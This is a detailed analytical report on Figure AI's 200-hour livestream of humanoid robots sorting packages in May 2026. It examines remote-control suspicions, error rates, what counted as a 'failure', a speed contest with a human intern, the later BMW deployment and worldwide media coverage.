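The evidence that names increase sympathy for robots is stronger than the evidence that they exaggerate what robots can do. Darling and colleagues measured hesitation, and the Roomba researchers studied attachment and habits, but neither asked whether a name leads people to overestimate a robot's skill. Adcock's post of 14 May shows how it might. The names in "Bob, Frank, and Gary running 24/7" make it easy to think that each robot worked nonstop, when the team worked around the clock and each robot spent much of the day on a charger.

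The tags probably began as a reply to the chat and became publicity within hours, when Adcock used the names to advertise the second day. Adcock went much further than the tags when he spoke of the robots as living things. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by Figure AI founder and CEO Brett Adcock*, picked out his line "We're building a new species here". But Figure's affection for its machines had limits. Figure AI's *F.02 Decommission* (2026) opens with "We love Figure 02" and then describes how the company trained robots of that model to jump into molten steel.

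## 14 to 18 May: disputes over remote control, errors and what the broadcast showed

Some viewers decided that a person was controlling the robots, mainly because one robot had raised a hand to its head. A robot that copied its operator's arms would make that movement when the operator pushed a slipping headset back into place. The theory was already circulating when TechRadar covered the first eight hours. Its reporter was not convinced, partly because Figure "has no reason to lie". That argument is weak, since a company that sells autonomous robots has an obvious reason to exaggerate how autonomous they are.

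### The raised hand

A Tesla robot had made a similar gesture five months earlier. At an event in Miami in December 2025, an Optimus humanoid handing out water knocked some bottles off a table, moved both hands up towards its head and fell over backwards. *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that people online thought the robot might have been copying someone taking off a headset. Nobody outside Tesla knew what had happened, but the suspicion was reasonable because people had remotely controlled some of the Optimus robots that mingled with guests at a 2024 event, which Tesla had not advertised.

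Adcock responded to the theory about his own robots on Bloomberg Television on Friday 15 May, about 50 hours into the run. "There's absolutely no teleoperation into this," he said, according to The Star. He said the robot sometimes moves its left hand up and out of the way when it turns left to get packages, although he also said viewers would see this "every single time the robot turns for packages".

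Viewers could check this explanation, because a movement that avoids an obstacle should recur whenever the obstacle is in the way, while a person would adjust a headset at odd moments. Pain, who was watching out of curiosity, wrote on 20 May that the robot lifts its left arm whenever it turns towards the chute, to keep the arm from hitting a metal wall. Pain may have known about Adcock's answer by then, but The Star's report of the interview doesn't mention the wall.

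That makes the headset theory an unlikely explanation for the usual gesture. It doesn't fully settle the question, because TechRadar described a robot touching its head "at one point", and a single touch could be a different event from the habitual lift. Someone could count from a recording how often the hand rises with and without a turn, but nobody seems to have published such a count.

Even a genuine headset gesture would not prove that someone was controlling the robot live. Figure has trained its package-handling networks on demonstrations by teleoperators. If an operator had sometimes reached for a headset while recording, the network could have learned the movement and repeated it with nobody controlling the robot. A regular lift does not prove autonomy either, because a remote operator would also have to get the arm past the wall.

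The robot's mistakes are better evidence that it was working by itself. Pain noticed that it often misjudged depth and closed its hand about an inch short of a package. It could do this five or six times in a row before resetting, whereas a person who missed the same envelope twice would reach further the third time. When the packages lay in an unusual arrangement, the robot wavered between them until one moved or it reset.

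The pace also makes a hidden operator less likely. Figure reported in 2025 that its robots, once sped up, handled packages faster than the people who had demonstrated the task, so operators would probably struggle to sustain a pace of three seconds per package for days. This is Figure's own finding, though, and practised operators might do better. The length of the run is weak evidence against remote control, because operators can work in shifts, as the robots did.

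Network records would be a more direct test. To control a robot remotely, an operator needs to receive images from it and send commands back. Outgoing data alone would prove little, since the Figure 03 can upload data for training, but a steady stream of incoming movement commands would strongly suggest remote control. A simpler test would be to disconnect the working robot from the network between changeovers and see whether it kept sorting. An outside observer at Figure's headquarters could watch this test and look for operators in other rooms.

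There is no sign that anyone carried out either test. Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoid robot demonstrates 8-hour warehouse shift*, which summarises a report by the news site Moneycontrol, noted that the report gave no details of how closely people supervised the robots or whether anyone intervened off camera.

Someone could have helped the robots off camera without controlling them remotely. Pain thought somebody out of view was using something like a broom handle to nudge packages down the chute when the robot got stuck. Nobody has confirmed this, and Pain's post appeared five days after the Bloomberg interview, so it may not describe the first 50 hours. If Pain was right, the robot's movements could still have been autonomous, but a warehouse would have to pay someone to nudge the packages. Adcock had told Bloomberg that the robots worked without intervention, and Scott Walter's original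 challenge was about working a shift without human help.

A hidden teleoperator therefore seems unlikely, and an employee who occasionally freed a jammed package seems quite plausible.

### Figure's earlier claims about BMW

Some people also had reasons to distrust Figure in particular. In February 2025, Adcock wrote on LinkedIn that the company had "a fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations" and named BMW as its first commercial customer. But BMW spokesperson Steve Wilson told Jason Del Rey of Fortune that only one Figure robot was working at the South Carolina plant at any given time, and that it was practising outside production hours. It picked up metal parts and placed them on a fixture, where another kind of robot would weld them together.

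By the time Fortune reported on the work in April, it had moved into live production hours, but one robot was still doing one task. Wilson would not say whether BMW had one Figure robot or several taking turns, so "fleet" may have been loosely true. Moving parts to a welding fixture is harder to describe as "end-to-end operations".

BMW referred questions about the discrepancy to Adcock. Neither he nor Figure's representatives responded to Fortune. *Figure AI CEO skips live demo, sidesteps BMW deal questions onstage* (Temkin, 2025) reports that Figure later objected so strongly to at least one article about its work with BMW that Adcock publicly threatened to sue the publication.

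These reports came up again during the broadcast. Market Briefs' *Figure AI Just Ran Humanoid Robots For 30 Hours Straight* (2026) called them a "track record question" for Figure. But the dispute was about how much work the robots were doing. Fortune did not accuse Figure of controlling them remotely, and it stressed that nobody denied the partnership was real. The project seems to have grown afterwards. According to Glitchwire, the BMW deployment helped move more than 90,000 parts and contributed to the production of over 30,000 vehicles.

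So the BMW episode is poor evidence that someone was secretly controlling the robots, but a better reason to examine Adcock's wording closely. The phrase he repeated most during the broadcast was "zero failures".

### What went wrong at the belt

Viewers saw errors. On the first afternoon, in the thread Messerschmidt had joined, Alan Timm wrote that the robot was almost perfect at placing soft packages label down. But many boxes ended up with the label sideways, and one soft package fell off the side of the conveyor.

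The boxes caused more trouble, even though Figure had described soft bags as one of the hard parts of the job. A likely reason is that a box has six sides, four of which leave the label pointing sideways, while a flat envelope has only two, so the robot just has to decide whether to turn it over. Pain's favourite movement was the one the robot used for boxes, which Pain wrote "looks like a magic trick" when it works. The robot hinged the box with its fingers, swung it round and landed it the right way up.

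Ayanna Howard, a roboticist and dean of engineering at Ohio State University, saw similar problems. She pointed to barcodes facing the wrong way and a package the robot knocked off the conveyor, according to Humanoid.guide, which summarises a Business Insider report of 15 May. TechRadar's reporter, who had not watched all eight hours, saw only "a couple of exceptions" to correct sorting.

Only Pain suggested a rate, writing that the robot tended to fling one package in every hundred off the side of the belt. At the first day's average of about 1,270 packages an hour, that would be one about every five minutes, or about 100 in an eight-hour shift. The figure is an impression rather than a count, and it dates from a week into the run, when performance may have differed from the start. But it is compatible with what the others saw, because someone watching for ten minutes would see only about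 two packages fall on average.

The robots also paused. In the resets Pain describes, the robot raised its arms to chest height, repositioned its feet and started work again. Pain added that it was "a bit of an event for chat" when something went wrong.

### What counted as a failure

Figure counted an error as a failure only if it stopped the work. If a robot throws a padded envelope on the floor and reaches for the next one, the error doesn't count because the work continues. Adcock could therefore announce "zero failures" while robots reset themselves and lost packages. Heise reported his claim for the whole run, and also reported that robots had dropped packages on the floor or placed them badly on the belt.

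This is a legitimate way to measure reliability. Factories make a similar distinction when they rate a machine by multiplying three figures: the share of planned time it runs, its speed compared with the target, and the share of output that is good. "Zero failures" concerns only the first figure. If a team of robots never stopped and always kept to the target speed but placed one package in ten wrongly, it would have no failures in Figure's sense but would score only 90%.

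For the quality of the output, Adcock gave no result, only the 90% goal for packages that flip for scanning. A company normally sets a goal that it has not yet met, which suggests that the rate was below 90% at the time. What this means for a warehouse depends on which packages Adcock had in mind:

- If the 90% applies to all packages, a team that met the goal would still misplace about 127 packages an hour, or roughly 1,000 in an eight-hour shift.
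- If it applies only to packages that need turning over, the overall result would be better. Suppose half of them arrive with the label already down and the robot leaves those alone. Then 95% would end up the right way, which is about the rate Figure reported for its older robot in 2025.

The Star's report doesn't make clear which he meant. Either way, the goal shows that Figure did not consider the problem of turning packages solved, even as it advertised a run without failures.

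It is also unclear how long a stop had to last before Figure would count it. Jungco reports that Figure claimed "no downtime" after 30 hours, while Adcock told Bloomberg a day later that there had been "almost no downtime". Adcock gave a total of close to 60,000 packages in about 50 hours, or one every three seconds. That rules out very long stops but not short ones. An hour's halt would have reduced the total by about 1,270 packages, or 2%, which rounding could hide.

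Bettors needed a more exact definition of failure. The Polymarket prediction market *How long will Figure's F.03 Robots Run Without Failure?* defined it as two consecutive minutes in which the package counter did not rise, enough time to sort about 40 packages at the usual pace. Under this rule, dropped packages and brief resets did not count as failures, much as Figure treated them, but the threshold was fixed and anyone watching the counter could apply it.

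The betting suggests that such a stop may have happened. Prediction-market contracts pay a dollar if an outcome occurs, so their price roughly shows how likely traders think it is. According to Orrery's *The market moved*, the price for a run of between 100 and 200 hours had jumped from about 20 cents to 99 cents in a day by about 18 May. The robots were still working and would not reach 200 hours until 21 May, so traders must have had some reason to be almost certain that the run would fall short of 200 hours under the rule. The simplest explanation is that the counter had already stood still for two minutes at some point after hour 100. Polymarket also offered another market with the same rule but a clock that started when the market opened, which would make sense if the original clock had stopped.

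This evidence is indirect. Traders had staked only about $16,000, and they may have been reacting to a rumour or to news about when Figure planned to end the broadcast. But if there was a two-minute stop, Figure could claim zero failures only by not counting it.

### The same packages again

Errors mattered less on the looped conveyor than they would in a warehouse. Jesse Coors-Blankenship, the investor who had described the loop to Business Insider, saw the run as a test of reliability, not a realistic measure of how much work the robots could do in a busy fulfilment centre.

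A package with its label facing sideways would make extra work for an employee in a warehouse, but on Figure's loop it could come round again and the robot would get another attempt.

At Pain's rate of one in a hundred, about 600 packages would have fallen off the belt in the first 50 hours. Somebody must have been putting packages back, unless the loop held far more than 600 or some mechanism caught the ones that fell. The robots could still have been autonomous, but people would have been maintaining the test while the robots worked, and a warehouse that used them would need people for the same job.

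The loop also limited how many different packages the robots handled. If it held 500, for example, each one would have come past about 120 times in the first 50 hours. There was still some variety, because a package could arrive at a different angle or half hidden under another one. The robots' repeated misses show that they could still fail on packages that had come past before.

Variety matters because a network can do well on objects like those in its training data and badly on others. Pain had met this problem in a project to detect roof damage in drone footage, where a hundred roofs were not enough training data for the system to cope with different tiles, light and weather. Adcock told Bloomberg that Figure had more than $1 billion in cash and that its biggest constraints were training data and manufacturing capacity, not money. If data is the constraint, an outsider would most want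 to test the robots on unfamiliar packages, and a loop is badly suited to that.

On the other hand, a loop suits an endurance test well. Nobody has to deliver some 30,000 packages a day to an office building, and the workload stays steady, so a slowdown would point to a problem with the robots. They did not obviously slow down. Jungco's figures of more than 38,000 packages after 30 hours and nearly 50,000 after almost 40 are close to the first day's pace.

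### The roboticists' judgements

Howard was impressed that the robots appeared to have run for so long without a failure, but she thought they still looked more like a "science project" than machines ready for real logistics work. Apart from the errors, she objected that the robots did only one small part of package sorting. A logistics centre also needs somebody to recognise a torn label, deal with a burst bag or decide what to do with a parcel that doesn't belong there. Roboticists call this exception handling, and it is a large part of what makes human workers useful.

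Both of Howard's judgements can be right. Any warehouse robot needs hardware that can run for days, and humanoids had rarely shown this in public. But running for longer does not make a robot better at handling exceptions, so Howard's criticism would apply to a run of any length.

Asked about the livestream at an event in San Francisco, Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the rival company Agility Robotics, replied, "Congratulations. We did that two years ago." He was referring to his company's humanoid Digit, which has worked for customers including Amazon, the logistics company GXO and the industrial supplier Schaeffler.

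Hurst has an interest in playing down a competitor's success, and his "that" could refer to two different achievements. If he meant putting humanoids to work for customers, his point is strong, because Figure staged this run at its own headquarters with packages it had chosen. A customer's warehouse is a harder test, since the customer decides what arrives and notices when something goes wrong. But Digit's work has not necessarily involved the same skills. Fortune describes an agreement for Agility's robots to move containers in a warehouse for the clothing company Spanx. Containers are rigid and uniform, so a robot moving them doesn't have to find a barcode on a crumpled plastic bag or turn the bag over with its fingers. Hurst's remark also leaves open whether Digit had ever worked for 24 hours without stopping.

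The best argument for Figure is that Adcock announced this run the day before it began and then showed it for hours, including the bad grasps and fallen packages that an editor would have cut. Almost everything critics knew about the robots' errors came from Figure's own broadcast. Pain liked the broadcast for a similar reason, describing it as something real with "no editorial layer on top of it".

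But Figure had chosen the task, the packages and the camera angle, and it could practise beforehand. Viewers could judge how the robot moved and how often it fumbled, but they could not see the other end of the conveyor, the people around it or the repair area. Glitchwire, which was enthusiastic about the run, listed cost, safety certification, maintenance and performance in varied conditions among the things the run had not proved. A warehouse operator would need the maintenance record in particular. When the robot Frank left the rotation on the second day, viewers could not tell whether it needed a new part or only a pause.

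## 17 to 21 May and after: the contest with an intern, the end of the broadcast and later events

By the fifth day of the broadcast, the robots were keeping up the pace that Brett Adcock attributed to human workers, but no human had done the same job on camera. On 17 May Adcock posted on X, "We got bored. Time for Man vs. Machine." Figure then livestreamed a ten-hour contest between the robots and one of its interns, Aime.

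### Ten hours at the belt

Aime and the robots did the same task as in the broadcast, according to BeInCrypto's *Human Intern Beats Figure AI’s Humanoid Robot in 10-Hour Contest*. Aime handled 12,924 packages and the robots 12,732, so he won by 192, or 1.5%.

Aime competed against a relay of robots, although BeInCrypto describes his opponent as a single robot. ForkLog's *Figure AI’s Robots Defeated by Human in Parcel Sorting Contest* (2026) reports that one robot replaced another after about an hour, and that the next change came more than three hours later. The second robot's turn was much longer than the hourly turns Alan Timm had noticed on the first afternoon, and it fits the four-hour battery life Adcock gives. So the robots could work for longer than an hour at a time, even if Figure had preferred shorter turns at the start.

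California labour law entitled Aime to meal and rest breaks, and the robots kept working while he took them. ProPakistani reports that they overtook him around the fifth hour, after he went to the bathroom, but that he later regained the lead. Polymarket took bets on the winner during the contest. Many people were confident that the robots would win, and people generally expected Aime to tire. ForkLog says he slowed down, though not enough to lose. He finished with blisters on his fingers and told Adcock that his left forearm was "basically broken".

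The ten-hour contest must have started by about 4:15 p.m. on 17 May, Californian time, because ForkLog published the final scores at 09:14 GMT on 18 May, which was 2:14 a.m. in California. It may have ended after midnight. Adcock announced the contest on 17 May, and his post with the scores is dated 18 May. Notebookcheck places the contest during the livestream, although Heise's statement that it took place "previously" could suggest that it came before the 200-hour run. ForkLog adds that the robots went on sorting after Aime had finished.

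The contest may also explain the prices on Polymarket, where people bet on how long the robots would run. Under the market's rule, the run ended if the package counter stood still for two minutes, and the prices had suggested that this happened at some point after hour 100. The contest began, at the latest, a little over 100 hours into the broadcast. If Figure paused the counter to set up the contest or to clear up afterwards, the run could have ended under the rule without any robot failing. This is only a guess, since no report describes such a pause.

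### The pace without the breaks

Adcock gave Aime's average as 2.79 seconds per package and the robots' as 2.83. Dividing ten hours (36,000 seconds) by their totals of 12,924 and 12,732 packages gives the same figures. The averages therefore include the time Aime spent eating and resting, so he must have averaged less than 2.79 seconds per package while he was working.

How much faster Aime worked than the robots depends on the length of his breaks, which Figure does not seem to have published. California law requires employers to provide at least a 30-minute meal break and two paid ten-minute rests in a ten-hour shift. If Aime took exactly that, he worked for 33,000 seconds and needed about 2.55 seconds per package, or roughly 1,410 packages an hour. The robots sorted 1,273 an hour, so he was about 11% faster while he was at the belt. If his meal break was an hour instead, he needed about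 2.41 seconds per package.

By the same estimate, Aime would have sorted about 235 fewer packages and lost the contest if he had taken a third ten-minute rest. The law would have entitled him to that rest if the shift had been slightly longer than ten hours.

The robots' lead at the fifth hour also looks less striking once the breaks are counted. The meal break has to start before the end of that hour. Someone who worked at a steady 2.55 seconds per package and had taken lunch and one rest by the halfway point would have been about 250 packages behind the robots then, but would still have won. Lunch may therefore have mattered more than the bathroom break, and the robots' lead is not good evidence that Aime was slowing down.

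### What one intern's win can show

Some commenters on the first day had doubted that the robots were anywhere near human speed. The contest is good evidence that they were wrong, at least for this task on this belt. The robots worked only about 2% faster than their average for the whole broadcast. Aime probably worked faster than a person normally would, since he was competing in front of a live audience and hurt his arm doing it. He comfortably beat the three seconds per package that Adcock had given as the human pace, and a warehouse could hardly expect its staff to work like that every day.

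On the other hand, Aime was an intern at a robotics company, and an experienced package handler might have been faster or kept up the pace with less strain. One person's result can't show how much people vary. Figure also employed him and set the terms of the contest. A narrow human win was good publicity for Figure, because it made the robots look competitive and left room for a rematch. There is no evidence that anyone fixed the result, and Aime's blisters suggest he was trying. Still, a proper comparison would need several experienced workers, several days and an independent scorekeeper.

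The scores also count only the packages each side handled, not how many landed with the barcode facing down, and no report mentions a penalty for mistakes. Viewers had seen the robots leave boxes sideways and knock packages off the belt. A difference of two percentage points in accuracy would be worth about 255 packages, which is more than the margin, so counting only correctly placed packages could widen Aime's lead or overturn his win, depending on how accurate he was compared with the robots.

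BeInCrypto points out that a human lead over ten hours may not extend to a full working week, because the robots can run across shifts. At Aime's average, a person working 40 hours a week would handle about 51,700 packages. A team of robots running all week at the broadcast's average pace would handle about 210,000, roughly as many as four such people. Figure used at least three robots to keep up that pace, and somebody may also have had to put fallen packages back. The business case therefore depends much more on what three robots cost to buy and maintain than on a difference of a few hundredths of a second per package. Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoid robot nearly matches intern in sorting test* lists uptime, integration with conveyors and scanners, and safe handovers between people and machines among the factors that will determine whether warehouses adopt the robots.

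Adcock drew a bolder conclusion when he posted the scores: "This is the last time a human will ever win." That is quite plausible for a repeat of the same contest. The robots needed to be only 1.5% faster to match Aime's total, and Figure had cut its time per package by about 30% since the video of June 2025. Matching his estimated pace between breaks would take a further improvement of about 10%, which also seems achievable. Notebookcheck wrote that the prediction did "not sound entirely unrealistic".

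But "a human" includes many people who sort packages better than one intern. The robots' speed on intact packages would also help them much less if the contest included torn labels and burst bags and scored how each side handled them.

### The end of the run

Figure had said it would run the robots until something failed. Traders Union's *Brett Adcock* reported this aim when the run passed 50 hours, and OODA Loop's *Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Sort 88,000 Packages in 72 Hours* called a mechanical breakdown the "stated endgame". The run ended instead at 200 hours, with 249,560 packages sorted and, according to Adcock, no failures. Counting from the morning of 13 May, the 200th hour ended at around 6 p.m. California time on 21 May, which is consistent with Notebookcheck finding the stream still live that day.

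The package counts reported during the broadcast can be used to check whether the robots slowed down. The second-to-last column shows the time on air divided by the number of packages.

| Time on air | Packages | Seconds per package | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | over 30,000 | 2.88 | AI Brief |
| over 50 hours | over 63,000 | 2.86 | Traders Union |
| about 72 hours | 88,000 | 2.95 | OODA Loop |
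| 81 hours | 101,391 | 2.88 | The Machine Herald |
| over 110 hours | over 140,000 | 2.83 | The Rundown Robotics |
| 200 hours | 249,560 | 2.89 | Heise |

The small ups and downs probably come from rounding. At the overall average of about 1,250 packages an hour, for example, the robots would have reached 88,000 after 70 and a half hours and 140,000 after 112. Between the two most precise counts, at 81 and 200 hours, the robots handled 148,169 packages in 119 hours, or one every 2.89 seconds, compared with one every 2.88 seconds in the first 81 hours. Any wear on the machines did not noticeably slow the team.

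The total also seems to leave out Aime's packages. If it included his 12,924, the robots' own average after hour 81 would be about 3.17 seconds per package, much slower than during the contest or at any point before it.

A longer run is better evidence of reliability than the first day alone. A team that failed at random once a day on average might well have got through the first 24 hours, but it would have only about one chance in 4,000 of getting through 200 hours. A team that failed once every three days on average would have about a 6% chance. So if Figure's count is right, the team's failures were probably more than three days apart on average. They may have been much rarer, but Figure stopped the test before finding out.

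This still depends on what counted as a failure, and some reports use narrower wording than Adcock's. Human Progress, quoting Interesting Engineering, says the robots did not have "a single hardware failure", and Heise opens with 200 hours "without a hardware problem". Both phrases could be true even if software had caused a stop.

The calculation also covers the team as a whole, so it is weaker evidence about each machine. If three robots shared the work equally, each spent about 67 hours at the belt, which is less than two ordinary working weeks. If Frank, Rose and Jim were all separate machines taking turns with Bob and Gary, the average was only 40 hours. Joints, cables and fingertips that last that long might still wear out within a few months, which would matter to a customer deciding whether to buy the robots.

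### Figure 03 at BMW

On 25 June, five weeks after the broadcast ended, BMW Group (2026) announced that Figure 03, the model used in the broadcast, would start work at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where Figure 02 had worked the year before. The job is sequencing, which means putting parts in the order the assembly line needs them.

Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* (2026) describes how parts arrive unsorted in large containers and the robot sorts them into a trolley, which then goes to a collection point. From there an automated train or a transport robot takes the parts to the workers who fit them to the cars. Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) adds that the robot has to place each part in the correct slot, often using both hands, and pull the heavy wheeled trolley. The robot runs on Helix-02, the same control system as in May.

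This is a better test of a humanoid than the conveyor was, because the robot has to move around and use its weight. It also answers part of the criticism from Ayanna Howard and Jonathan Hurst, since BMW decides which parts arrive. Mistakes probably matter more too, because a part in the wrong slot could reach a worker expecting a different one, whereas a badly placed package on Figure's loop could come round again.

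Neither announcement gives the number of robots BMW is using, their working hours or their error rate. Figure calls the work the "first demonstration" of Figure 03 in a logistics workflow at the plant, and BMW says that development is continuing in parallel at Spartanburg and at Figure. That sounds like an early trial rather than routine production. Ulrich Wieland, who runs production control and logistics for BMW Manufacturing, calls the earlier project a "pilot", while Adcock says in the same press release that it proved humanoids "are no longer lab experiments". Wieland's description is safer, given the earlier dispute over what Figure's robots were doing at BMW.

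### Household chores, names and a rematch

In September, Figure published another long demonstration, this time of household chores. It was probably not live, since Adcock (2026) posted it on X on 17 September as a finished video, with the words "Here's 4 hours of our robot doing zero-shot work in 30 rental homes". "Zero-shot" means Figure had not trained the robots in those homes. The description of the video as a livestream seems to come from a picture caption in Koetsier (2026), *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*.

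The company reported that robots using a newer control system, Helix 2.5, completed 237 of 420 trials (56%) of tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). A version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour succeeded in 9% of trials. Figure gathers such data through an app called Index, which pays people to film themselves doing chores. Adcock had told Bloomberg during the May broadcast that training data was one of the company's main constraints, and the gap between 9% and 56% suggests he was right.

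Viewers could watch the robots' mistakes live in May, but Figure never published a success rate for that demonstration. It did publish one in September, with a strict definition, though viewers had to trust its choice of footage. At normal speed, the four-hour video would have only 34 seconds for each of the 420 trials, which is hardly enough to make a bed, so it probably shows only some of them. Modern Robotics & A.I. noted in December that no independent party had tested any of Figure's home demonstrations.

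Neither Figure's nor BMW's announcement about Spartanburg uses the names Bob, Frank and Gary; both refer to "Figure 03". According to Figure's account of 30 September, the company turned to its online audience again when it retired its Figure 02 robots, asking what to do with them. Arnold Schwarzenegger, who played a robot that ends up in molten steel in *Terminator 2*, told it to melt them. Figure found a willing foundry in Imatra, Finland, and made a film of the result. As with the name tags, the company took up an outside suggestion and used it for publicity.

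It is less clear whether Aime or anybody else got a rematch. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s profile of Adcock, published on 6 December, does not mention one. This is only weak evidence that there was no rematch, because the profile covers his whole career and also omits the first contest. Adcock would have had good reason to publicise a win for the robots, given his prediction.

By then Adcock was arguing with Elon Musk instead. On 18 November Musk said that most humanoid demonstrations were staged, giving the example of a robot that could no longer find an apple after somebody moved its table. Five days later Adcock posted a clip of a Figure 03 picking up an apple and finding it again after a person had moved the table. He called it "zero shot and fully autonomous". The clip addresses Musk's example, but it lasts only 41 seconds and, unlike the May broadcast, cannot show how many attempts came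 before it.

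## How many watched, and how news media around the world reported it

Anyone could watch the May broadcast for more than eight days, but nobody seems to have published how many people did. Reporters instead gave view counts taken from different platforms at different times.

| Reported figure | Time | What the figure seems to count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| over 1.5 million | first 8 hours | views on X | Humanoid.guide |
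| over 3 million | first 24 hours | views on X | Humanoid.guide |
| 10 million | while the 24-hour run was still a plan | views of the "original video" on X | TechRadar |
| hundreds of thousands | after about 27 hours | views, with no platform named | El Output |
| over 1,000 | 21 May | people watching at one moment, apparently on YouTube | Notebookcheck |

Humanoid.guide took its figures of 1.5 million and 3 million from Business Insider. TechRadar's figure of 10 million is hard to reconcile with them, because its article described the 24-hour run as a plan and so should predate the count of 3 million. The article may have come out later than its wording suggests, since its writer mainly covers weekend news and the broadcast began on a Wednesday. Or TechRadar and Business Insider may have used different counters, since X has more than one.

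### What X and YouTube counted

X shows a view count with each post. According to X's *About view counts*, the number goes up whenever a logged-in user sees the post, whether in a feed, in a search or on a profile. The user doesn't have to play the video. Someone who sees the post on a computer and again on a phone adds two views, and X tells developers that the count is "not unique".

X counts plays of the video separately. X's *Media Studio Analytics* defines a play as at least two seconds of viewing with at least half of the player on screen, and the same rule applies to live broadcasts. If an account puts one video in several posts, X adds the plays together. The count excludes people who aren't logged in and people who watch the video embedded on another website, so it can understate an audience as well as overstate it. If TechRadar used the number on Adcock's first post and Business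 Insider used the number of plays, both could be right.

In May 2026, YouTube counted a view when somebody clicked to watch a video or kept watching past the first seconds. On 24 August, YouTube (2026) began counting views from the first frame, even when a video starts automatically on the home page, and renamed the older measure "engaged views". The May broadcast's view count is therefore best compared with the engaged views of livestreams after the change.

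According to *How engagement metrics are counted*, YouTube may freeze a count while it looks for fake views, and it discards "low-quality playbacks", such as one person playing the same video on several devices. Someone watching the livestream on both a laptop and a phone could count twice on X but only once on YouTube.

Notebookcheck saw the number of concurrent viewers, meaning how many people were watching at the same moment. YouTube's *See your live stream's metrics* distinguishes this from views, the total number of times people opened the stream while it was live.

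### Views and people

View counts don't measure how many people watched or for how long. Alan Timm, the hobbyist who left the stream running in the background while he worked, may have added only one view in an afternoon, while a fan who checked on Frank ten times could have added ten. On X, pausing on the video for two seconds while scrolling also counted as a view.

The average audience therefore depends heavily on how long people stayed. If each of 3 million plays on X lasted only the minimum two seconds, they would total less than 1,700 hours of viewing, or an average audience of about 70 over the first day. If people stayed for an average of five minutes, the audience would have averaged more than 10,000.

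Notebookcheck's low number is consistent with the high ones, because a steady audience of 1,000 produces 144,000 views a day if people stay for ten minutes on average, and 720,000 if they stay for two. Notebookcheck also checked the stream more than a week after it began. If its writer did so during the European working day, it was night or early morning in California.

The figures cannot be added together, because the 3 million already includes the first 1.5 million, and one person could contribute to X's post count, its video count and YouTube's count within a few minutes. YouTube gives channel owners the total watch time, average view length and peak number of concurrent viewers. Those figures would answer much of the question of how many people watched on YouTube, but none of the reports includes them.

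Many writers treated the number of views as the number of people watching. El Output wrote of both "hundreds of thousands of people" and "hundreds of thousands of views" in the same article. The Rundown Robotics likewise gave both figures in the millions, and Bloomberg reported "millions of viewers". Market Briefs joked that the robots had "out-rated most of cable news this week", but television ratings usually measure the average audience during a programme, so they aren't comparable to a running total of views.

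Noqta's *Figure AI's F.03 Humanoids Cross 200 Hours of Nonstop Package Sorting* (2026), from Tunisia, reported "more than 10 million views" on 22 May, the same number TechRadar had reported much earlier in the run. The count had presumably risen since, so Noqta was probably repeating an old figure. The broadcast clearly drew wide attention, and millions of people may have watched at least briefly, but it is unknown how many watched for longer than a few minutes.

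### From country to country

The first reports were short and stayed close to what Figure had posted. On 14 May, Mishra published a few sentences and a link to X on the Indian news app Inshorts. Another Indian report, The Mainstream's *Figure AI humanoid robot completes autonomous 8-hour warehouse shift*, compared the run with Figure's earlier one-hour trials and called it a "major milestone". In the United States, Ticong wrote with buyers in mind, arguing that a long run shows whether a machine still works safely "after the novelty wears off".

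By 15 May, Business Insider had broadened the story with comments from an investor and people in robotics. Adcock spoke to Bloomberg Television the same day, and Bloomberg's report focused on whether anyone was controlling the robots. The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, ran Bloomberg's text on 18 May with no Malaysian angle.

British coverage and some Indian coverage also focused mainly on doubts about the robots' autonomy. TechRadar wrote in its headline that "not everyone is convinced it was fully real". According to Humanoid.guide, the Indian news site Moneycontrol described viewers searching the video for glitches and signs of remote control. The Moneycontrol story appeared on 17 May and was still about an eight-hour shift, although the robots were by then in their fifth day.

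In Germany, Heise published a short account after the run ended. It mentioned the dropped packages and called the event a stunt, but didn't discuss jobs. Notebookcheck focused more on the audience and said the monotony and the robot's small delays made the stream compelling. It reported that Figure extended the run because viewer interest was unexpectedly high. At the time, Adcock attributed the extension to the lack of failures, though the large audience may also have encouraged him.

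American outlets emphasized the names. Market Briefs called the broadcast reality TV, and The Rundown Robotics called it a "bingewatch". Fox News used the names to introduce a more serious question: what will happen to people who do this work today? It answered cautiously, noting that packages vary, equipment fails, and businesses will want independent evidence as well as the company's claims.

ProPakistani and El Output drew almost opposite conclusions about jobs. ProPakistani, reporting the contest with the intern on 18 May, wrote that physical work "still looks hard to automate" and that office workers had more to fear. It cited a prediction by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, that AI could automate many desk jobs within 12 to 18 months. The Spanish site El Output concluded from the first day's package counts that manual labour was no longer safe from automation.

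Neither result is strong enough to support the conclusion drawn from it. The intern won by 1.5%, too small a margin to show that physical work is safe, and El Output had credited one robot with the whole team's output.

El Output focused most on what the robots would mean locally. It suggested that a humanoid might suit Spain's many small and medium-sized companies because they could use it in buildings laid out for people, without rebuilding them around fixed machinery. It also gave the opposing case, that a machine designed only for packages would be simpler, steadier and probably cheaper. It was unusually specific about the errors, reporting that the robot would drop a box and go on to the next one, whereas a person would pick up the dropped one.

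Nearly all of these reports mention endurance, which Figure had designed the event around. The other themes varied more. South Korean coverage made jobs the headline, while Heise and Bloomberg did not mention them, and TechRadar did so only by quoting a Reddit user's joke that the robots were "stealing jobs from warehouse workers AND streamers".

### South Korea and part-time parcel work

South Korean newspapers connected the broadcast with part-time parcel-sorting jobs. On 15 May, when the robots had been running for about 35 hours, The Asia Business Daily published *Will Parcel Sorting Part-Time Jobs Disappear?* The next day The Financial News named an employer in *Coupang Part-Time Jobs May All Disappear*. Readers who had never heard of Figure would know Coupang, the online retailer, and could picture its sorting workers.

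Both newspapers built their stories around viewers' comments. The Financial News quoted "we're cooked" and a prediction that parcel jobs would pass into legend. The Asia Business Daily quoted people who felt they were watching part-time warehouse jobs disappear, or who thought a logistics centre would soon need only one person. One commenter wrote, "My job could disappear in a few years."

The Asia Business Daily also quoted viewers who were less impressed. "For now, human hands are still better," one wrote, and another thought the robot had suffered a "meltdown" when it froze and had to reset. The newspaper called the reaction mixed and noted that Figure had given no date for commercial use.

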